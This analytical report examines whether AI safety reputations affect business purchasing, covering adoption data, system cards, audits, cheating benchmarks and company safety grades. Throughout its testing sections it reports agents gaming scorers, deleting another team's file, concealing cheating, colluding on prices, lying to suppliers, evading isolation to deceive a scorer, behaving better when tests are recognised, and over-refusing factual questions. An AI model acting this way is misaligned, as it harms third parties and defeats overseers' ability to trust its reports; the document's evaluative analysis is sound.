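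OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the ban. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some people who installed Claude that weekend were rewarding Anthropic and others were punishing OpenAI, but rankings don't show how many were in each group.

Consumers don't sign enterprise contracts, so payments by businesses are better evidence. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices, publishes a monthly index of how many US businesses on its platform pay for AI. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the index samples more than 85,000 businesses and counts those that make any payment for AI during the month.

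| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Gain in percentage points | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 2.8 | |
| February | 24.4% | 4.9 | Super Bowl advertisements; ban on the 27th |
| March | 30.6% | 6.3 | First full month after the ban |
| April | 34.4% | 3.8 | Anthropic overtakes OpenAI |

Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* gives the January figures, and its *How did Anthropic do it?* gives the February ones. The ban came with one day left in February, so nearly all of that month's gain came before it. March was even better, and Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off" when the government called Anthropic a security risk.

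The estimated effect of the dispute depends on how much Anthropic would have gained in March without it. If Anthropic would have repeated February's gain, the dispute added about 1.4 points. But the monthly gain had grown by 2.1 points from January to February. If it would have grown by that much again, Anthropic would have gained 7 points in March, and the dispute reduced its gain by 0.7 points. Four months of data is too little to tell which assumption is better.

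Other things were changing as well. Anthropic and OpenAI had just released new models, and Menlo reports that AI agents overtook people as users of one large model marketplace in early February. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) reported that Anthropic had surging sales, several viral products and a large funding round before the ban. The designation also probably scared some customers away while the publicity attracted others, so a small net effect could be the result of two large, opposing effects.

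The index can also miss expensive losses, because it counts a firm that pays for one $20 subscription the same as one that spends millions. Kharazian (2026) calculates in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Anthropic could therefore have lost large defence contractors, as Fortune reported, while its number of paying businesses rose.

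Any lasting damage to OpenAI from the dispute was hard to find by autumn. In October 2026, 40.6% of Ramp's businesses paid OpenAI and 44.8% paid Anthropic. Both figures are well above April's, partly because Ramp's levels for both companies jumped in between, so they are a poor measure of the change since spring. Within October, though, spending on OpenAI's models grew by 2.1% and spending on Anthropic's by 0.5%.

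### Getting onto the list

Of the three effects, the entry condition has the best evidence, as long as "safety" mostly means protecting data and having the right paperwork, such as the SOC 2 report a bank might demand. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers when available, citing trust as well as easier integration and procurement. Trust in established suppliers helps Microsoft more than Anthropic. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), based on a July survey of 3,003 US business decision-makers, found that Microsoft Copilot was the most widely adopted product at large companies.

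The adoption of Chinese models shows how narrow a buyer's safety requirement can be. In 2025 Menlo attributed their limited use partly to companies' reluctance to send requests to Chinese providers. By September 2026, downloadable models had grown to 19% of US enterprise usage, and 岳 reports that Chinese ones took 89% of the money spent on them. The obvious attraction is price, since downloadable models average $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed ones. Companies can run these models on their own servers, so they may have kept their rules about where data goes, and they may never have had any about how a model behaves.

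Grok's growth supports the same conclusion. Its offensive posts and images gave it about the worst public record of any major model, but in October it was the fastest-growing in Ramp's index. The share of businesses paying its developer, which Ramp now calls SpaceXAI, rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Kharazian attributes the growth to its coding tool and a popular agent. Some businesses may have ruled Grok out over its record, but that record evidently did not stop thousands of others from paying for it.

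Many purchases also never reach anyone who could set conditions or reject the product, such as a bank's security staff. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual employees adopting a tool, compared with 7% for ordinary software.

### Winning a close contest

The best evidence that a safety reputation can break a tie between vendors is Ramp's finding that in February Anthropic won about 70% of contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thought the two companies' coding tools were roughly comparable and OpenAI's were cheaper. He suggested that Anthropic had become "cool" and that choosing between the two might be becoming a statement of identity. After the Pentagon dispute, the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had both announced that they were using Claude.

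Kharazian offered this as a guess, and product quality is a simpler explanation. The executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey thought Claude was better for software development, so they didn't need another reason to choose it.

Most customers don't have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. In January, 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and businesses were cancelling the two at nearly the same rate, about 4% a month. Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding it as a second supplier. A safety reputation matters less as a tie-breaker when a company can buy both products for different jobs.

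A safety reputation should matter most when a company picks the platform that will run its agents, since an agent acting alone can do more damage than a chatbot. In an August 2026 survey, 52 of the 75 companies with OpenAI's agent platform used it as their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) with Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Companies may have chosen more on the basis of software tools than on their view of the models, but Anthropic's safety reputation was not enough to put its platform ahead.

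Safety may well decide some close contests for business, though the market data cannot show how many. This is especially likely in regulated industries, where Anthropic's reputation for governance is most relevant.

### Charging more

In early 2026, Anthropic charged more than OpenAI and was still turning customers away for lack of computing capacity. Buyers may have paid more because they valued safety, or because they thought Claude wrote better code. Price has become more important since then. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that both companies cut prices over the summer and the average price per million tokens fell by 41% from its March peak. Some businesses now set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 23% of organizations named token prices as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure,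 up from 11% a month earlier.

Experiments and surveys can provide more direct evidence of willingness to pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a November study of AI agents for everyday life and work, separated whether people would pay anything from how much they would pay. Greater trust in AI went with higher odds of paying a monthly fee, with an odds ratio of 1.52. That is equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 60% in the share of people who would pay. Among people who would pay, trust had no significant association with the amount.

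One would expect that pattern if trust leads people to accept a product but not to pay more for it. The study measured trust in AI generally, not in one developer, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. The amounts people said they would pay may also be higher than what they would actually pay.

The clearest exception is *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), in which participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the amount that made economic sense given the possible loss, and people who chose personalized AI bid more than that. So people will pay for protection when they know what they are getting. But the label removed all risk of a leak, and according to the study, many real labels cannot offer so strong a signal. No developer can currently guarantee that a model will never deceive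 its user.

These participants were individuals spending small sums, or imagining it, and a bank's purchasing committee may behave differently. A choice experiment could find out. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this method with 829 people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany, who chose between pairs of AI systems with different traits for medical, financial or educational use. To put a price on safety, researchers would show corporate buyers many such pairs, with cost and the success rate of attacks among the traits. They would then estimate how strongly each trait affects the choice:

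*premium = effect of the safety improvement ÷ effect of each extra dollar*

Suppose cutting successful attacks from 5% to 1% adds 0.6 to a product's appeal on the model's scale, and each extra $1,000 in price subtracts 0.2. Buyers would then pay up to $3,000 more for the safer product.

A vendor could run a more realistic test by selling the same chatbot at two prices and including a capped guarantee against data theft by attackers only in the more expensive version. Sales would show what customers would pay for the guarantee, and claims made under it would show whether the vendor had priced it correctly.

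## Testing whether a model is as safe as its seller says

A bank willing to pay more for a safer model has to find out which model is safer. Developers publish their own assessments in the system card that comes with each release. In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, a summary of the card, quotes that sentence next to another in which Anthropic judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model so far.

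A model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. If it misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, it is one and a half times as dangerous on average. An alignment score measures only the misbehaviour, so a bank buying the model also has to consider what the model will have access to.

### How a model gets its score

Much of the evidence for such claims comes from what Anthropic calls an automated behavioral audit. Staff describe situations in which a model might misbehave. For example, an AI agent doing a company's accounts might find that it lacks permission to open a file it needs. A second AI model simulates everything around the model under test, including the manager's messages, the files and the error messages, while the model under test decides what to do. A grader, usually another AI model, reads the exchange and scores it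 for several kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic averages the scores and compares the new model with others in a chart.

The marks run from 1 to 10, and lower is better. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of that part of the card, Mythos Preview averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperating with misuse. Even averages this low can include some very bad exchanges. The average would be 1.4 if 60% of exchanges got a 1 and 40% got a 2, but also if 95% got a 1 and 5% got a 9. Nobody should give a model with the second set of marks access to a payments system. A buyer should ask what share of exchanges got very bad marks, and read a few of those exchanges.

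The audit is one of many tests. Anthropic's November card, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also covers what the model does when a task is impossible, whether it breaks out of a restricted environment, and what the UK AI Security Institute found.

Anthropic's results have not improved with every release, and publishing the worse ones makes its better ones more believable. In June, the company found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and claimed that it was better aligned than other developers' models. In September, Anthropic reported a "slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1 and rated its alignment risk as low, up from very low for Mythos Preview. The rating for Mythos 5.2 is still low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with it.

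Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported safety results mainly as changes from the previous Gemini model. A customer can use these results to decide whether to upgrade, but they don't show whether to buy from Google in the first place. OpenAI let outside testers examine GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of their findings were unflattering.

Developers also use "safe" to mean protected against misuse, which is different from alignment. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduces Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use". "Safe" here refers to the filters against misuse, which are the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These filters may well stop a criminal from using the model, but they have little to do with whether it oversteps its permissions while doing a company's accounts.

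### What the seller decides

A developer that writes its own test scenarios can also use the results to train its models. If Claude opens forbidden files in a simulated office, Anthropic can train the next model not to, and that model will do better in simulated offices. The improvement may carry over to real offices, or only to settings that resemble the test. Rivals' models have not been trained on these results, so comparisons tend to favour the company that runs the test. In simulations from summer 2026, Anthropic tested 14 models from six developers, and six of the 14 were its own.

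Outsiders can check some safety claims. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source version of its auditing tool, in October 2025, so a rival that disagrees with its score can run similar tests with its own scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in summer 2025. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes, so either company could have used the result to promote its models.

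The seller also decides what a result means. In one test of Mythos 5.1, a version trained to comply with any request ran a simulated influence campaign and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive", because the test seemed so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but a low score would probably not have prompted as much scrutiny of the test. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's marginal decisions about risk categories "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. He wants the company to state in advance what score would change its mind.

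Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human and AI graders can be unreliable at spotting when an agent has cheated. Efroni therefore plants a shortcut in each task and has software record whether the agent takes it. This removes the need for a grader's judgment, but it measures only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to plant.

Asking a model about its behavior is no substitute for testing it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models whether they had done anything suspicious in its tests, they did not consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, a bank that relied on its agent's own account of a job would miss many cases where the agent broke the rules.

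After its models gained unauthorized access to real systems, which it also disclosed in its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before release "remains challenging" and called the work "unsettled science". This makes it hard to be confident in any comparison chart, including Anthropic's own.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell the difference. Models were shown a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one test and one real transcript, it would give the test the higher probability of being a test 83% of the time. The human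 comparison group scored 0.92.

Unlike those models, which had been asked to look for tests, others bring the subject up unprompted. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the automated audit's exchanges. *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that Mythos Preview was about 30% more test-aware than Opus 4.6, although much of the increase came from how Mythos Preview phrased its refusals.

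These rates may be too low, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic looked for signs of unspoken recognition in the model's internal workings and ran experiments that suppressed them. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress this recognition, some of its good behaviour depended on recognizing the test. Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse under such suppression in some of Anthropic's tests.

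A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise behaves as it would at work. Then

*true failure rate = measured failure rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognized)*

If a model passes every test it recognizes as a test, its measured failure rate understates its true one. With a measured rate of 1%, the true rate is about 1.15% if the model recognizes 13% of the tests, a difference that hardly matters, but 5% if it recognizes 80%. A buyer who knows only how often the model's output mentions being tested cannot tell which case applies.

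A model that recognizes a test doesn't always look safer as a result. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to game a test of whether models deliberately underperform. In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, the model was completely wrong about what the test measured, so its strategy didn't work. A model might also behave worse in a test it recognizes if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. The correction above could therefore be in the wrong direction for some tests, especially hacking exercises that look like games.

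### Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing the results of its own tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, either by fooling the scorer or by overstepping a limit to finish the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using, without filing a report.

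| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first seven places, so the two companies' newest models do well on this measure. But a developer's name doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will do. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and more often than Gemini 4 Neon. Google made both the worst model in the table and one of the better ones.

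The small differences at the top deserve little weight, though the same doubt doesn't apply to Grok 4.7. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which would make 125 runs across 25 scenarios, and 0.8% of 125 is a single run. (The actual count must differ somewhat, since 4.1% of 125 isn't a whole number.) If two models equally likely to cheat each did 125 independent runs and cheated six times between them, a split of one to five or more uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

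Gray Swan has several interests in this market. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. According to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, the company also sells tools for attacking AI systems and for enforcing rules on them, so alarming results help its business. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, whose models ranked first. Fortune (2025) reported that he led OpenAI's safety committee, which can ask OpenAI to delay a release.

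None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, and Gray Swan publishes its results by model and by environment. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions suit one company's models.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, gets many of its attacks from public contests, which have drawn 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the new edition offers $300,000 in prizes. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking, so brand reputation shouldn't affect the results. In November, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against an Nvidia model.

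### Other testers, other rankings

The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, ranked the companies differently when it tested older models. It gave each model 475 runs in tests of hacking ability and counted any shortcut that broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the GPT models are too close to rank. Anthropic's model did better than at least GPT-5.4, whereas OpenAI leads in Gray Swan's table. The companies may have changed places with their newer models, or the two tests may measure different behavior.

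METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Forkast, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. In the British tests, Sol was in the middle of OpenAI's range.

Andon Labs, a start-up that has worked with Anthropic on a shop run by Claude, tests how models behave when they manage simulated businesses. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also reports that Fable 5 lied to suppliers about having rival quotes. Anthropic had found the two models' behaviour roughly comparable. Twelve runs each is a small sample, and if the models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. But a company about to let an agent negotiate with its suppliers would learn more from these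 24 runs than from an average over scenarios unrelated to buying or selling.

Most such tests judge one model at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, those that rarely cheated on their own mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so catching the first cheater did little to prevent more cheating.

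Cheating also carried over to new tasks. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat get accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A bank could therefore choose a model that very rarely cheats in solo tests and still get a lot of cheating when several agents using that model work as a team.

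Something similar happened outside an experiment in July 2026. Faisal writes that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a hacking test exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Honest at work, overconfident in conversation

A model that rarely cheats may still make things up. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks them factual questions that they must answer from memory or decline to answer. It then calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for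 Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Measure (lower is better) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | 0.8% (Astra) | 4.1% (Opus 5.5) | 8.0–19.5% (Gemini 4 models) |
| Guessing when it lacks the answer | 59% (Astra) | 50% (Opus 5.5) | 4% (Argon), 11% (Carbon) |
| Chemical weapons safeguards broken in one attempt | 1.4% (Astra) | – | 5.7% (Neon) |
| Biological weapons safeguards broken in one attempt | 2.9% (Astra) | – | 6.2% (Neon) |

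OpenAI has the best figure on cheating and the worst on guessing, and Google has the reverse. Any of the three companies could advertise with a true statistic. Google's newest models were also among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads.

Even the guessing rate needs care, because it leaves out how much a model knows. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is

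*wrong answers = (1 − share answered correctly) × guessing rate*

Suppose one model answers 95% of a bank's questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, so it gives a wrong answer to about 3% of all questions. A second model answers 50% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest, so it gives a wrong answer to 5.5%. The 95% and 50% figures are invented. The second model is more honest, in that it guesses less often when it can't answer correctly, but it misleads more customers. The bank's chatbot looks fees up in documents, so its error rate could be quite different from one measured without them.

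Artificial Analysis sells research subscriptions to businesses that are choosing models, and private testing to companies that make them. Like Gray Swan, it has to stay credible with buyers while earning money from model makers. It also tested the models under unequal conditions, with Astra and Opus 5.5 at their maximum effort settings and Carbon at a lower one.

Safety features can also distort comparisons of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions depended on how the testing firm Vals AI handled questions blocked by the model's filters. When a second model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When Vals counted them as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Both scores are correct, but the first is closer to what a customer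 would experience with Opus 4.8 switched on as a fallback, while the second shows what Fable 5 could do alone with its filters on.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues asked whether tests labeled as safety tests measure anything besides a model's capability. If the tests don't, a developer can train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which is what the study means by "safetywashing" in its narrow sense.

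The researchers first needed a single number for capability. They took 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most:

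*capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂*

Here each *z* is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. For the 26 chat models in the study, this one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for one of Mistral's largest.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With *n* models and no ties, it equals

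*1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n(n² − 1))*

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

The study found a correlation of 0.787 between capability and scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers have used to measure alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so these two alignment tests were about as closely tied to capability as one capability test is to another. Their scores also correlated with the amount of computing power used in training, at 0.798 for MT-Bench and 0.615 for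 Chatbot Arena.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral understanding, also correlated closely with capability, but scores on some bias tests did not. More capable models tended to score as less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge, since a model that knows more biology also knows more that could help someone build a weapon.

A safety gain can be real even when a benchmark correlates highly with general capability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But Ren and colleagues argued that a vendor should not get separate credit for an improvement that any larger model would have brought. They also acknowledged that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, because a test that measured nothing would have one too. They recommended that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation.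 Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that builds safety benchmarks, so they had a professional stake in which kinds of benchmark counted as real measures of safety.

The study's models are now very old, and public votes on chatbot answers are a weak test of whether a model would deceive anyone. Later evidence on behaviour is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable recent models, which fits the pattern, but Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse despite being more capable. The Decoder quotes the UK AI Security Institute as concluding that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, "and not just raw capability". Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that handle text or images and still considered it unclear whether safety was keeping pace with ability, partly because most evaluations cover only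 one kind of threat.

A buyer can apply the study's idea without the statistics. If a vendor presents a better safety score, the buyer can ask how rival models of similar ability scored on the same test. A score well above theirs suggests the vendor did something specific to improve safety.

### The "most secure model yet"

In March 2025 Fortune published *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025), which attributed that claim to an independent audit by Holistic AI, a London firm. The article reported that Holistic AI tested Anthropic's newest model with 37 known jailbreaks and 200 prompts on sensitive topics, and checked the answers to the second set for misinformation, bias and reckless advice.

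| Model | Jailbreaks blocked, out of 37 | Unsafe answers, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 37 | 4 (2%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 22 (11%) |
| Grok-3 | 1 | Not tested |

OpenAI's o1 also blocked every jailbreak, so Claude ranked first because of only four answers out of 200. If the two models had been equally safe, either would have been equally likely to fail each of those four prompts, and the chance of the same model failing all four would have been 2 × (½)⁴, or one in eight. The audit gives much stronger evidence for preferring either model to DeepSeek R1 or Grok-3.

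A perfect score on 37 prompts is also limited evidence of safety. Even if the prompts were a random sample of attacks, as many as 7.8% of all such attacks could still succeed (at 95% confidence). But the prompts were known tricks, which developers can prepare for, and a determined attacker would try something new after each failure.

Holistic AI, which sells security, risk and compliance services for AI, shared its report exclusively with Fortune. A dramatic ranking was good publicity for both the firm and Anthropic, though Lazzaro gives no sign that Anthropic paid for the audit. Holistic AI wrote of "flawless adversarial resistance". Lazzaro was more careful below the headline, warning readers that "security doesn't equal safety". The audit covered Claude's written replies to 237 prompts, so a bank that wanted to let Claude move money between accounts would have needed a different test.

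## Rating the company: commitments, conduct and outside grades

A buyer can learn little about a company's next model from test results for the current one, and the next may arrive within weeks. A bank signing a three-year contract, or a pension fund buying shares, also needs some idea of how carefully the company will handle models it has not built yet. A few nonprofits try to assess this by grading the companies themselves. They work mostly from what companies publish, so their grades are better evidence of what companies promise and disclose than of how they act.

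### First place with a C+

The best-known grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how to weight the indicators within them. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains equally.

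The table leaves out two domains, risk assessment and governance. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
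| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

Anthropic can truthfully advertise that it came first. But a company can come first because its rivals are worse, and the experts were grading against absolute standards, by which the winner earned a C+. One of them called Anthropic's plan for keeping control of future systems "sensible but entirely inadequate". Between the December 2025 edition and this one, OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C while Anthropic's grade stayed the same, so Anthropic pulled ahead on paper without improving its own grade. (The letters exaggerate some gaps, since OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points.)

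A more basic limitation for a company buying a chatbot is that only four of the Index's 37 indicators are test scores for how models behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warned readers not to treat the grades as certifying that a model performs safely in use.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify most of what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also cannot see some of the most important practices, such as how much a company spends to protect its models from theft. The institute also has political aims, and one of its indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organized. A company that disagrees with that call could lose marks for its opinion, though one indicator out of 37 can have only a small effect on the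 total.

### Grading the promises

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, grades more narrowly, scoring the plans in each developer's frontier safety framework for finding, measuring and controlling catastrophic risks. In mid-2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". It has since updated its ranking.

The most detailed work of this kind is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written at SaferAI. It marks 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 marks is published with the passage it is based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that thinks a mark is unfair can point to the exact sentence it disputes. Anthropic again came first, with 34%. Cohere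 came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also combined the best mark any company got on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. Every part of it already exists somewhere in the industry, so a company can't easily call the standard impossible.

| What the framework should cover | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
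| Measures to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The 54% is the simple average of the last column, which is consistent with equal weights for the four parts. The biggest gap is in the first row, where companies could copy arrangements that banks have had for decades. The median company scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75%. In the last row, every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them, and wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause.

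Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation learned its methods from decades of accidents. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a company may not follow its written commitments. Their template came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, so SaferAI was grading companies against its own idea of a good framework.

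Anthropic came first in all three rankings, but they aren't three independent opinions. SaferAI's staff produced two of them. The third, from the Future of Life Institute, used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although the institute's own experts did the grading.

### Whether paperwork beats conduct

If one company promises to stop training at a certain danger threshold but doesn't, and another stops there without having promised to, a grader who reads frameworks will rank the first company higher until someone finds out what happened. Real grades have a milder version of this problem. Campos has said that Google scored comparatively low, despite doing some good safety research, because it made few solid commitments. A company with no senior risk officer could likewise raise its score by creating the post and describing it well, even if the officer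 never stopped anything.

The Index's published letter grades allow a rough check on how much this matters. They average 2.55 for Anthropic, 2.10 for OpenAI and 1.95 for Google DeepMind. Without information sharing, the best domain for all three, the averages fall to 2.40, 1.98 and 1.80. So openness raises their grades a little but does not explain their order. Anthropic also leads in current harms, the domain that depends most on test results and incidents. But the experts had to rely heavily on company documents in the other domains too, and this calculation cannot correct for that.

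Reviewers for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* described a persistent gap between the companies' published frameworks and their practices. In July the institute added that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

Graders still have good reason to reward companies for publishing promises, because a published promise gives outsiders something to hold the company to. If graders only punished broken promises, companies would be safest publishing none. A fairer scheme might give two grades, one for what a company has promised and one for how well it has kept its promises when that was inconvenient. Anthropic's framework has existed long enough to be graded this way.

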